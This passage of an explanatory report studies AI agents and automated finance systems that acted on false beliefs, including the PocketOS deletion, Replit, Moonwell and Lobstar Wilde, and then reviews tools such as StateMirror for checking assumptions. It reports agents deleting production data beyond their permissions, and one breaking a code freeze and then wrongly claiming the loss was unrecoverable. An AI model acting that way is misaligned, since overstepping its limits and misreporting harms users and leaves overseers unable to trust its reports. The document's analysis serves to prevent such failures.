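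On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. The customers therefore lacked complete records for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently full, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. The OECD entry, an AI-generated summary, reports "significant data loss", which was real on Saturday but temporary.

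Railway could recover the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Crane had good reason to think the newest usable backup was three months old, but this was false too.

### Three beliefs and the queries that could have tested them

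An investigator can work out which beliefs an action rests on by asking what would have to be true for it to be harmless. This doesn't require knowing what happened inside the model. For the PocketOS deletion, three conditions matter most:

| What had to be true | What was true | Read-only query | Did Railway offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volume belongs only to staging | It held production data | List the project's volumes and look for this one in production | Yes |
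| The token reaches only staging | It reached the whole account | Ask for the account holder's name, which only an account-wide token can obtain | Yes |
| The backups are elsewhere | The customer's backups were on the volume | List the backups and where each is stored | Partly: the API listed backups, but only the documentation explained what a deletion does to them |

The volume queries were available before the incident. A copy of Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* from 14 April, ten days earlier, explains how to list a project's volumes and look up a volume in a particular environment.

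Before a deletion, a gate should check whether the volume is in production and block the deletion if it is. Checking whether the volume is in staging isn't enough, because one Railway volume can exist in several environments. In mattijsdp's forum thread *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, users and staff discuss a setting that creates a volume in every environment at once. If PocketOS's volume was created this way, the agent could have been right that it belonged to staging and wrong that it belonged only there. A staging check could then have passed and let the deletion through. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms this explanation.

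Guessing what a deletion will affect is risky even for people who know the platform. In serendipity-sws's *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, a customer who wanted to remove an unused database from staging without harming the live one asked before deleting it. A Railway employee replied that the delete option in the service's own settings affects only the environment on screen, while an option in another menu deletes the service from every environment.

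The second belief was even easier to test. According to Railway's *Public API*, a query called "me" returns the user's name and email address, but only for an account-wide token. The query would have returned a name for the token the agent found, which would have proved that the token reached far beyond staging. A token limited to one environment can instead be used to run a query called "projectToken", which identifies the environment.

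Railway's API returns HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, even when it rejects a query, and reports the rejection in a list of errors. A gate that checks only the status code could mistake a rejected "projectToken" query for proof that the token is narrow. The gate should require an environment identifier in the response and compare it with the identifier for staging.

Checking the third belief required the documentation as well as a query. Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, a line that Crane also quotes. A gate that only counted backups could have found several recent ones and approved the deletion, even though it would delete them too. Better evidence would be a recent copy with another provider, preferably one that someone had successfully restored as a test.

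It would also have been wrong to expect that the deletion could be undone. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer who had two volumes attached at the same place deleted the wrong one with the same API call. The customer describes doing this personally, so the mistake is not limited to AI agents. In the customer's thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that the dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion but the API deleted immediately.

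Three extra queries would have used little of Railway's rate limit, which is at least 1,000 API requests an hour on paid plans. Knowing which three to send is harder. Tools such as StateMirror try to extract an agent's assumptions automatically.

### Other agents that acted on false beliefs

Two incidents in July 2025 involved different mistakes. The engineer Vanlightly describes how Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was trying it out. The agent tried to create a folder, did not detect that the command had failed, and began moving files to the missing folder. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file to the folder's name. Each later file then gets the same name and can overwrite the one before it, until only the last is left.

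The agent assumed its command had worked, like the operators who trusted a valve light that showed only that a command had been sent. Listing the new folder before moving anything would have exposed the mistake. The folder's existence was a postcondition of the first command and a precondition of the next, so one check could have covered both.

The other incident happened to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent changed a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change production. It deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good and that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and, as Vanlightly recounts, got the data back.

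The deletion was mainly a question of permission, because the freeze prohibited the agent from changing the database, whatever it contained. The agent's claim that a rollback was impossible was a false belief about the system, and could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had accepted it. An agent's report that something is impossible therefore needs checking as much as its report that something is safe, especially when someone is about to give up on recovery because of it.

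In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a case in which an agent was wrong about which system was live. The engineer Alexey Grigorev had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the software mixed up live resources and duplicates. The agent tried to delete the duplicates but instead erased the production network, services and database, which held years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support and admitted that he had relied too heavily on the agent. A fresh query to the cloud provider could have shown that the supposed duplicates were serving the live site.

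### Why the confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted an instruction never to guess and wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" without verifying this. It also listed the other rules it had broken. Crane presents the answer as a written confession. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected that the model had just produced text to suit the question.

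The objection is sound. A language model writes an answer from the text it has been given, which by then included the project's rules, the delete command and a question about why it had done this. It could write a detailed apology from that text, whatever had led to the deletion. The model has no record of its earlier beliefs apart from any reasoning it wrote down at the time.

The agent may have assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, or it may never have considered environments at all. It could easily have written "I guessed" in either case, so the confession is weak evidence that it made that assumption. An agent's "yes" when asked whether it is sure is similarly weak evidence. Fortune reports that Replit's agent said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. This does not show that the software was in any such state, but an investigator could check the log for queries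 that wrongly returned nothing, since these could have caused a false belief.

"I didn't verify" is one of the easier parts of the confession to check, because a complete log of the agent's commands would show whether it had looked up the volume. Crane's post includes the delete command but not the steps before it. For incidents like this, companies should keep the full sequence of commands and results, along with any reasoning the model wrote before acting.

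The instruction not to guess had a related weakness, because it helps only if the model can tell a guess from something it knows, and models often confirm their own wrong answers. An instruction to look up every volume in production before deleting it would be more useful, since a gate can check that the lookup happened.

### The dispute over the cause

Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed to stop destructive commands, and Railway for deleting a production volume without confirmation, issuing powerful tokens and storing backups on the volume they were meant to protect. Cooper describes a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and called an old part of the API that lacked the 48-hour delay. Many Hacker News commenters blame Crane for leaving such a token where the agent could access it and having no recent backup outside Railway. A podcast episode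 listed on Poddtoppen mostly blames backup design, credential handling and excessive permissions, but also faults Claude for breaking its instructions.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, but a copy of the documentation from October 2025 shows that Railway already offered tokens restricted to one environment. Crane was right about operations, because none of the three token types customers can create in the dashboard is restricted to a task such as managing domains. Abdelwahab accepts that the token creation page did not make the right choice obvious.

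A narrower token might not have saved the database. PocketOS used the token for its customer-facing domains, which were presumably in production, and a token restricted to production could still have reached the production volume. In mattijsdp's thread, a token of this type creates a volume, so it could probably delete one too. To prevent the deletion through permissions alone, PocketOS would have needed a token that could change only domains.

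Asking for confirmation has a similar problem. Crane wants people to approve destructive operations through a channel that an agent cannot use for them, such as text message. Several commenters point out that an agent would answer yes to an ordinary "Are you sure?" prompt. An agent that wrongly believes a volume is disposable has no reason to answer anything else. A person may do no better if the message shows only the identifier 3d2c42fb. The person could check the agent's belief if the platform looked up the volume and added to the message that the production database is using it.

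One commenter had built an API that works roughly this way. The first request changes nothing but returns a random code and a list of the resources the operation would affect. The caller must send the code back to carry out the operation. The code is valid only for that operation, so if the affected resources change in the meantime, the caller needs a new approval. This also narrows the gap between check and action that caused Amazon's outage. When the caller is an AI agent, the gate itself should compare the list with the approved target, because the agent could send the code back without considering the list.

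The three explanations are compatible. Accurate information about the volume would probably have stopped the agent, a weaker token would have made its request fail, and a delay would have let Crane reverse the deletion. But the corresponding fixes would prevent different accidents. Suppose PocketOS later gives an agent the job of deleting unused volumes. That agent needs permission to delete, and a person may have approved the task in advance. If it picks the wrong volume, the permission check will pass, and only a check of what the volume contains can stop it.

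### Limiting the damage of a false belief

Scoped tokens, delayed deletion and separate backups all reduce the harm from a mistaken command without testing the belief behind it. They can therefore protect against errors that nobody thought to list, including hazards that a gate misses because its conditions leave them out. An off-site backup, for example, survives the deletion whatever the agent got wrong.

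Railway already had a delay for deletions made through its dashboard. Abdelwahab explains in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, that destructive changes there required an administrator, plus a second login step if the customer had set one up. Railway then emailed the administrators and waited 48 hours. However, the sample code deletes a volume immediately unless the calling program requests a delay and supplies certain details. It would be safer to make the delay the default and require a special request to skip it.

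After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and backups. A deletion can still interrupt a service until someone reverses it, and if an agent deletes a payroll database that staff open once a month, they may not notice within 48 hours.

The delay also made a new false belief possible. In meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer reports that the API confirmed a deletion but the volume was still there. The customer concluded that the deletion had failed, but the volume was still within the 48-hour delay. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete it. A postcondition check should therefore accept "scheduled for deletion" as a separate state and read the scheduled date.

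Separate backups limit the loss to changes made since the last copy. With daily backups, that is at most 24 hours of data and about 12 hours on average, compared with the three months that PocketOS was missing on Saturday. Backups are less useful against errors that go unnoticed for months. Railway keeps its scheduled monthly backups for 89 days, so if an agent corrupts some records and staff discover it four months later, every remaining scheduled backup may contain the corrupted version.

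Railway also recommends that agents connect through a service with short-lived tokens, access only to projects the user selects, and a fixed set of tools. This limits where an agent can act, but an agent with access to the right project can still choose the wrong volume, although Abdelwahab writes that the service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Railway's own assistant goes further by holding destructive changes until a user reviews them, which works if the user can see what each change would affect.

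These protections work only when someone can keep a copy or delay the effect. A hosting company can hold a deleted volume for two days, but nobody can use a backup to reverse a cryptocurrency payment once the network has confirmed it.

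## Moonwell and Lobstar Wilde: false prices and balances in automated finance

In February 2026, two automated systems gave away large sums of cryptocurrency because they acted on false numbers. Moonwell, a lending service, valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, and bots took borrowers' collateral at that price. Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent with its own wallet, sent a stranger about $450,000 worth of tokens when it had set out to send about $300 worth. Some of the checks that banks and accountants have long used against such errors would have worked here.

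### Moonwell: a missing multiplication

Moonwell is a lending service made up of programs that run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain. A borrower deposits one token as collateral and borrows another. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation. Morpho's *Midnight Liquidation*, the documentation of another lending service, defines bad debt as a shortfall that lenders ultimately bear. Moonwell's programs get market prices from an oracle, a service that publishes outside data on the blockchain.

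One of Moonwell's tokens, cbETH, represents the currency ether (ETH) plus accumulated rewards, so one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. To find its price in dollars, software has to multiply two numbers:

1.12 ETH per cbETH × 1,964 dollars per ETH ≈ 2,200 dollars per cbETH

At 6:01 p.m. UTC on 15 February, Moonwell activated an upgrade to its price feeds. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) explains that the configuration named the feed for the first number instead of one that combines both. The feed correctly reported 1.12, but Moonwell's software therefore read that number as a price in dollars, which was too low by the missing factor of 1,964.

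Suppose Moonwell lends up to 80% of the collateral's value, and a borrower has deposited one cbETH and borrowed $1,500. At a price of $2,200, the borrowing limit is $1,760, so the loan is safe. At the false price of $1.12, the limit is 90 cents, and a bot can repay about $1.12 of the debt and take the whole cbETH. The borrower loses $2,200 of collateral but keeps the $1,500, a net loss of $700. Nobody has a reason to repay the other $1,499, which becomes bad debt.

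According to Rekt's anonymous article *Moonwell*, bots began liquidating loans in the same block of transactions as the upgrade. They seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, and at the false price they had to repay at most about $1,230 in return. Other users borrowed cbETH at the false price. With the same 80% limit, a $100 deposit is enough to borrow 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000. The bad debt came to $1.78 million, more than half of it in cbETH. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports 181 affected users.

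After four minutes, Moonwell's risk manager cut the cbETH borrowing limit almost to zero. This stopped new borrowing but not the liquidations. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Moonwell's post-mortem, which confirms the formula error and explains that correcting the feed required a five-day voting and waiting period that nobody could bypass.

### Did AI-written code cause the loss?

The code change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and many critics blamed AI. Rekt also concludes that the AI made the error, but its own list of Claude's contributions does not include choosing the feed. Claude improved the handling of negative prices, kept the software from deploying a shared feed twice and removed an unused line. It did not flag the wrong feed, and neither did the human reviewers or GitHub's Copilot, which left four comments. Moonwell's token holders then approved the upgrade with 99.1%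 in favour. There is therefore good evidence that Claude missed the error, but not that it introduced it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism and noted that a senior developer could have made the same mistake.

One of Claude's changes was a test that the price is greater than zero, which $1.12 passes. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy, quoted by Protos, pointed out that no test checked whether the price was sensible. The developers could have run the upgrade on a copy of the blockchain and compared the resulting price with the price on an exchange. An ordinary code audit is a poor substitute for this test, because auditors do not typically examine how a team has configured outside services, according to the security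 company OpenZeppelin.

### Medians, deviation limits and age limits

A lending service can check a price before acting on it:

1. Read the price from several sources that obtain it in different ways.
2. Confirm that each source reports the right asset in the right unit.
3. Discard prices older than an age limit, and stop if too few remain.
4. Take the median, as Airbus's computers do with most sensor readings.
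5. Compare the median with the last accepted price. If it has moved by more than a deviation limit, hold it until another source confirms the change.

The median helps only if the sources are independent at the point where the error enters. Price feeds often already combine answers from several operators. For example, Chainlink's page *wrsETH / rsETH Exchange Rate* lists the operators for one feed and a minimum number of responses. More operators would not have helped Moonwell, because all of them would have correctly reported that one cbETH was worth 1.12 ETH.

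Step 2 would have caught the error. Chainlink's page also names the feed's "quote asset", the unit in which it gives the price. A program could have found that the unit for Moonwell's feed was ETH and refused to use its value as a dollar price. Step 5 would also have caught it, because the price fell by 99.95%. The 0.5% "deviation threshold" on Chainlink's page triggers a new published value when the price has moved that far, but it does not reject implausible values.

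Separate operators can also depend on one disrupted market. In November 2025, an oracle valued wrsETH, a token that represents roughly one ETH, at about 1.65 million ETH. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker exploited the price within 30 seconds. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, puts the theft at about $1 million, apart from the bad debt. Protos traces the false price to the effects of a hack at Balancer, an exchange. If every operator takes its price from the same disrupted market, the median of their prices is also wrong, and only a deviation limit or a source outside that market can catch the error.

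A median can also fail when sources go missing. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest #7* describes a flaw in CometBFT, software that sets a blockchain's clock to a weighted median of the times its participants report. An attacker could attach a false address to some reports, which the software then silently left out. Suppose five equally weighted clocks show 10, 11, 12, 30 and 31. The median is 12, but without the first two it is 30. The developers fixed the flaw by making the calculation return an error when it cannot identify a participant.

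When software combines two prices, it should check that they come from nearly the same moment, as well as limiting the age of each. In *PYTH CBETH price feed is easily manipulated, resulted in me losing $33000*, a user of Morpho describes a market that calculated the value of cbETH in ETH by dividing one dollar price by another. At first the result was 2,538 / 2,327.50 ≈ 1.091. Someone then updated only the ETH price, to $2,405, and the result fell to 1.055. Liquidations began two seconds later. The cbETH price was then less than three minutes old, so both prices would have passed a five-minute age limit.

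### When a safety limit supplies the false price

The lending service Aave limits how fast the exchange rate of certain tokens can rise, so that an attacker cannot inflate a token's value and borrow against it. In March 2026, this limit itself produced a false price. Aave's software took a reference rate and the time of that rate, then added the most growth it considered plausible since then. According to *Post-Mortem*, an account on Aave's governance forum, the reference rate for a token called wstETH should have gone from 1.1572 to 1.2282, its value seven days earlier. Another safety rule allowed a rise of only 3% at a time:

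1.1572 × 1.03 ≈ 1.1919

The software saved 1.1919 but labelled it as the rate from seven days earlier. A week's allowed growth raised the limit only to about 1.1939, below the true rate, and Aave used the limit as the price. This price was 2.85% too low, enough to trigger the liquidation of $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts. The loans were still fully covered, so there was no bad debt, but borrowers lost money to the liquidators and Aave planned to compensate them.

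A deviation limit of 20% would have caught both of Moonwell's false prices but missed this one. A much tighter limit would often hold back true prices during a market crash, when lenders need liquidations to work. As on HAKUTO-R, a large gap does not prove the new reading is wrong. The software should avoid replacing that reading with an unchecked calculated value.

### Lobstar Wilde: a balance mistaken for a purchase

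The agent Lobstar Wilde ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model tools and stored notes. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's developer, pashpashpash, describes giving it a wallet with $50,000 and telling it to amuse itself. Strangers created a cryptocurrency token in its name and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

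One morning the agent's conversation stopped loading because it contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit. The developer started a new conversation and told the agent to read its old logs. The agent picked up its habit of giving tokens away from the logs, but it didn't learn that its wallet already held a large number of them, because it had never written this down. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before shortening a long conversation, but a crash skips that step.

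Someone then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token, checked its balance, and took the whole balance for the purchase. Valuing the tokens at the rate implied by the $450,000 total gives roughly these figures:

| | What the agent took to be true | What the ledger showed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the purchase | none | 52.40 million |
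| Tokens bought | 52.44 million | 0.035 million |
| Tokens after the purchase | 52.44 million | 52.44 million |

The agent's reading of its balance was correct. Its mistake concerned where the tokens had come from, and it sent all of them.

ChainCatcher reports a rival explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point and sent 52,439,283. The developer's explanation is more likely, because if the transfer emptied the wallet, as the developer writes, a slip of three decimal places would have had to match the whole balance by coincidence. The smaller number of tokens was also worth about $450, not $320, although the price may have moved. It is still reasonable to be somewhat cautious about the developer's story, because the mistake brought the project publicity and trading fees.

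### Reconciliation

Accountants test a balance by calculating a residual, much as engineers do with the level in a tank:

r = opening balance + receipts − payments − closing balance

If the records are complete, r is zero. The agent's assumptions about its wallet give

0 + 35,000 − 0 − 52,439,283 ≈ −52.4 million

if the receipt comes from the record of the purchase instead of the final balance. But a gate that took every number from the blockchain would get zero, because the ledger was right. To catch this error, the gate has to test the agent's own claim, "these are the tokens I just bought", against the purchase record. The agent could also have read its balance before and after buying, since the difference is the number of tokens bought.

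Reconciliation would not have caught Moonwell's error, because a false price does not change the number of tokens, and the ledger recorded every token correctly throughout the liquidations.

### Names, request keys and holding periods

Some banks check the payee's name before sending money. The payer's bank sends the name and account number the payer entered to the bank that holds the account, which replies that the name matches, nearly matches or does not match. The payer can then stop the payment. This check would catch a payment to the placeholder UNKNOWN_IBAN from the opening section. It would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde, which sent the tokens to the person it intended. Blockchain addresses also usually have no registered name to compare, so a gate would need its own list of known recipients. Moonwell had no payee, but checking a price feed's asset and unit follows the same principle.

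A unique request key prevents a different mistake, paying twice. Suppose an agent pays a $1,200 invoice and the connection fails before the answer arrives. The agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. With a request key, the process is as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a key for this payment and saves it before sending anything.
2. The payment service stores the key together with the result.
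3. If the agent retries with the same key, the service returns the stored result and does not pay again.
4. If the key arrives with a different amount or payee, the service rejects the request.

The key would not have helped in either incident, because neither involved a retry. But Lobstar Wilde's crash shows how the method can fail. An agent that loses its key in a restart may retry with a new one, and the service will treat the retry as a new payment. The software should keep the key outside the conversation or derive it from something permanent, such as the invoice number.

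A holding period delays a payment so someone can cancel it. Lobstar Wilde's usual gifts were worth a few hundred dollars, so a rule could have held any payment above $1,000 for an hour and alerted the developer. The alert matters as much as the delay because the developer learned of the mistake only when people online began to mention it.

At Moonwell, the upgrade passed a vote without anyone noticing the error, and the mandatory five-day process then kept the false price in place by blocking the correction. A better rule would make it slow to change a price feed but quick to suspend one. Suspending liquidations for long is risky in a real crash because the collateral may fall below the value of the loans. The suspension should therefore end as soon as an independent source confirms the price.

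### What agent-payment standards verify

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* shows that work on the standard will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Each purchase relies on two digitally signed documents called mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. In the simplest case, the user approves the finished order on a screen that no language model controls. Otherwise the user signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent signs the final mandates itself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the checks among three parties and requires ordinary code to carry them out:

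| Party | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The signatures, whether the order is the one the merchant created, and the user's limits on shops and items |
| Provider of the card or account details | The signatures and the user's limits on payee, amount and budget |
| Merchant's payment processor | Whether the payment details are valid for this order |

The merchant's check does test one of the agent's beliefs, which is its belief about the order's items and prices. The merchant signs the order, and the mandate contains a code calculated from that signed order. If the agent approves an outdated version, the code does not match and the merchant rejects the mandate.

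Most other beliefs are outside the protocol, which does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder a water filter, and the agent has the wrong model number. The user may not notice the error before approving the order, and the wrong filter then arrives even though every signature is valid. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) point out that AP2's signatures protect data only after signing. An attacker can feed the agent false catalogue data and obtain a valid signature for a purchase the user did not intend. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found the same gap in the first version of AP2, and honest mistakes get through in the same way. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment was available, so there is still little evidence of how the protocol performs in real use.

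AP2 only partly protects against duplicate payments. Each final mandate may authorise only one purchase, much like a request key. But if the user is present and the agent forgets an earlier purchase, it can assemble a new order and ask for a new mandate. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* also leaves open how to prevent duplicates if future versions let an agent split one authorisation across several orders.

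Other standards have a similar focus. The Universal Commerce Protocol uses AP2's two mandates to prove agreement to the order and permission to pay (UCP, 2026). OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol sets out how an agent creates, updates and completes an order. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) notes that neither this protocol nor AP2 specifies whether the product shown is the one the customer will receive.

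A mandate's limits can still reduce the money lost to a false belief. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user set an allowed range for the amount. A similar cap of $1,000 on Lobstar Wilde's wallet would have blocked the $450,000 gift, but it would still allow a $300 payment based on a false belief.

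## StateMirror and related tools: testing an agent's assumptions before execution

A spending cap limits what a false belief can cost, but the agent still acts on the belief. Several research tools from 2026, including StateMirror for coding agents, are designed to identify the beliefs a command depends on and test them before it runs.

### What a command takes for granted

Most commands depend on conditions that they don't state. "python reproduce.py" works only if the machine has a program called python and the current folder contains a file called reproduce.py. Shan and colleagues define the set of false assumptions behind an action a in a state s as

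H(a, s) = { p in φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

where φ(a) is the set of conditions the action needs, and ψ(p, s) is the result of checking condition p against the system as it is now. If python is installed but reproduce.py is missing, φ(a) has two members and H has one. If H is empty, the check has found nothing wrong.

StateMirror works out H in four steps:

1. It converts the action into a standard form that includes the command, its arguments and the current folder. If the command runs a Python script, StateMirror reads the script too.
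2. It extracts the conditions. For Python code, it builds a tree of the program's grammatical parts and looks for imports, file operations and so on. The line "from dvc import DVC" gives two conditions: a module called dvc exists, and it defines something called DVC.
3. It checks each condition with a read-only probe, such as looking for a file or searching a module's source code for a name. It never runs the action to find out.
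4. It reports each false condition to the agent, for example that dvc exists but does not define DVC.

The conditions depend on the operation. To read a file, the file has to exist, but to create one, only its folder does.

StateMirror does not use a language model. If it can't determine a value from the code, such as a file name the program computes at runtime, it leaves the condition out. If a probe is inconclusive, StateMirror lets the condition pass and records the uncertainty. This is reasonable for a coding agent, because a missed false assumption usually produces an error message and wastes a few steps. A gate that guards deletions should hold the action instead.

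### How often coding agents assume something false

Shan and colleagues first measured the problem in runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, on real Python bugs. They searched for calls that had failed with an error or that the agent's editor had rejected, and two of them judged whether a false assumption had caused each failure. They found 9,595 such calls among 120,801, or about 8%.

At least one false assumption appeared in 46.6% of the runs that failed to fix the bug and 32.3% of those that succeeded. Much of this gap comes from run length, because failed runs averaged 30 calls and successful ones 16. The rates per call are closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%. Difficult bugs may also cause both false assumptions and failure, so the figures don't show that one leads to the other.

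About 43% of the false assumptions concerned files and folders, and another 42% concerned Python modules and the names they define, all of which are easy to look up. In 30% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never got a corrected version to work. When an agent did recover, it typically took three steps and used 22,400 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

### How well StateMirror detects them

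For the evaluation, annotators labelled 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents. A false assumption lay behind 1,401 of them. Shan and colleagues compared StateMirror with three language models, and with a crude detector that flagged every condition it could extract without checking any:

| Detector | False assumptions caught | False alarms on other actions | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
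| StateMirror | 72.2% | 5.8% | 0.817 | 1.5 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 53.5% | 29.8% | 0.604 | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 54.2% | 38.6% | 0.587 | 14.5 s |
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 16.7% | 0.565 | 16.8 s |
| Flag without checking | 97.9% | 89.9% | 0.728 | 0.75 ms |

StateMirror's precision, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 0.940. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of false assumptions caught:

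F1 = 2 × 0.940 × 0.722 / (0.940 + 0.722) ≈ 0.817

StateMirror's F1 is 0.213 higher than that of the best language model, but F1 is a poor guide here because more than half of the test actions were faulty. A detector that flagged all 2,508 actions would score 0.717 and beat every language model in the table. The false-alarm column is more informative. The language models also had only a summary of the code repository, whereas StateMirror could look things up, so a model with read-only access to the files might do considerably better.

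Of StateMirror's 390 misses, 288 happened because it failed to extract the relevant condition, for example when a file name was hidden in a command option. Probes rarely returned wrong answers. StateMirror caught only 53% of the false assumptions from successful runs, mainly because many of them concerned things that exist only while a program is running. Following imports two levels further did not help much, since it found eight more false assumptions but raised 11 more false alarms.

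The live results are more encouraging. StateMirror checked 3,829 actions while SWE-agent worked on 385 tasks. It issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged actions then failed. On a rerun with blocking switched on, 46 false assumptions recurred, and in 45 of those cases the agent's next attempt worked.

In a larger trial, Shan and colleagues replayed 79 runs in which StateMirror had found a false assumption, this time letting it block actions. The agent finished 15.8% faster and used 11.8% fewer tokens, but it solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way. The 79 runs came from a set of 475, so the saving across the full set would be smaller. StateMirror blocked an action only if it could not work without the missing item, such as a file it had to read. It allowed tests to run even when a package was missing, because the resulting error could help the agent diagnose the bug.

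### Silent and visible failures

StateMirror's main benefit is saving time, because the errors it prevents, such as "file not found", are ones the agent would notice anyway. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies the more dangerous case, in which an action takes effect in the wrong place but reports success. Althoubi fixed the correct result of every test action in advance, so each trial could be classified as a success, a clean failure that the agent can recover from, or a silent failure.

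The first test used 9,930 shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) for 482 tools. A fifth were valid. The rest were split equally among four planted errors: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option, or an invalid short option. The checker tested whether the shell could parse the command, looked for the program, and compared the options with the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones.

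All 198 false alarms came from comparing options with the help text, because the checker had failed to extract some real options from it. The syntax and program checks raised none, because each tests exactly the property that makes a command invalid. A failed check therefore proves an error, except that on a real machine the program check can overlook shortcuts a user has defined and raise a false alarm. Together the two checks caught half of the invalid commands because Althoubi gave half of them errors of these two types. The share among a real agent's mistakes could be very different.

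A checker can also abstain when its evidence is weak. For example, the letters after the dash in "grep -rn" could be one option or two combined. When the checker abstained on such cases, false alarms fell from 10.0% to 7.0% and it missed no additional errors. However, none of the planted errors had this form, so abstaining could not have caused it to miss any in this test. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when a syntax or program check fails, and warning when an option looks suspicious.

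The second test covered 640 edits to Python files. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. Someone then adds a line near the top, so the code the agent meant to replace is now on lines 41 to 53. The editor replaces lines 40 to 52 anyway and reports success. After a one-line shift, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files.

An edit can instead quote the exact text to be replaced. The editor finds that text even if it has moved, and rejects the edit if the text has changed or appears more than once. No edit of this type failed silently. Rejecting ambiguous matches was essential, because 2.0% of edits went to the wrong place when the editor used the first match. Identifying the target by function name was less reliable. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of these edits changed the wrong function because another one had the same name.

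Exact quotation fails to match if even the indentation has changed. When Althoubi simulated such changes, only 17.6% of the exact edits succeeded, although the rest failed visibly. Approximate matching succeeded in 97.7% of trials and failed silently in 2.3%, but silent failures rose to 39% for edits with several parts. A stricter version accepted an approximate match only if it was at least 90% similar and clearly better than the next-best match. It failed silently once in 8,320 trials, but on changed files it could apply only about half of the single edits.

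These errors were artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, and all of them were valid, so the percentages don't measure how often agents make such mistakes. The mechanism doesn't depend on the model, though, because an editor that receives only a line number has nothing to compare with the file.

The same applies to identifiers such as db-7f3, and Althoubi advises against commands that rely on such opaque references. As with the drained routers in the CrossCheck section, the agent should add a claim that the gate can test, such as the database's name. If the identifier belongs to a database with a different name, the gate can reject the command, just as the editor rejects an edit when the quoted text does not match.

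### True, false or unknown

When a connection fails before the reply arrives, as with the $1,200 invoice in the previous section, an agent can't tell whether its command worked. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a layer of software around the agent's tools that checks the postcondition before it retries anything. The check has three possible answers:

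- True: the change is there, so the software reports success and sends nothing more.
- False: the change is not there, so the software sends the request again with the same request key.
- Unknown: the evidence is inconclusive, so the software waits and checks again.

The third answer is necessary because many services take a moment to show a change. If the software read an old copy and treated it as proof of failure, it would repeat an action that had already worked. The check also has to cover the whole result, because an invoice record may exist but lack its amount.

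The experiment used one small model, simulated tools and two tasks: activating a customer's account and sending a single welcome message, and recording an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed updates, partial writes and conflicts at three rates, and the agent did each task 25 times per setting. At the highest rate, an agent that retried without checking duplicated an action in 72% of account runs and 76% of invoice runs. With the check, both figures fell to 20%. Success on the account task rose from 64% to 100%, but success on the invoice task was already 96% without the check.

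A separate comparison on the account task suggests that checking matters more than retrying. Retrying blindly succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking and then retrying in 72%, and checking without retrying in 80%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance.

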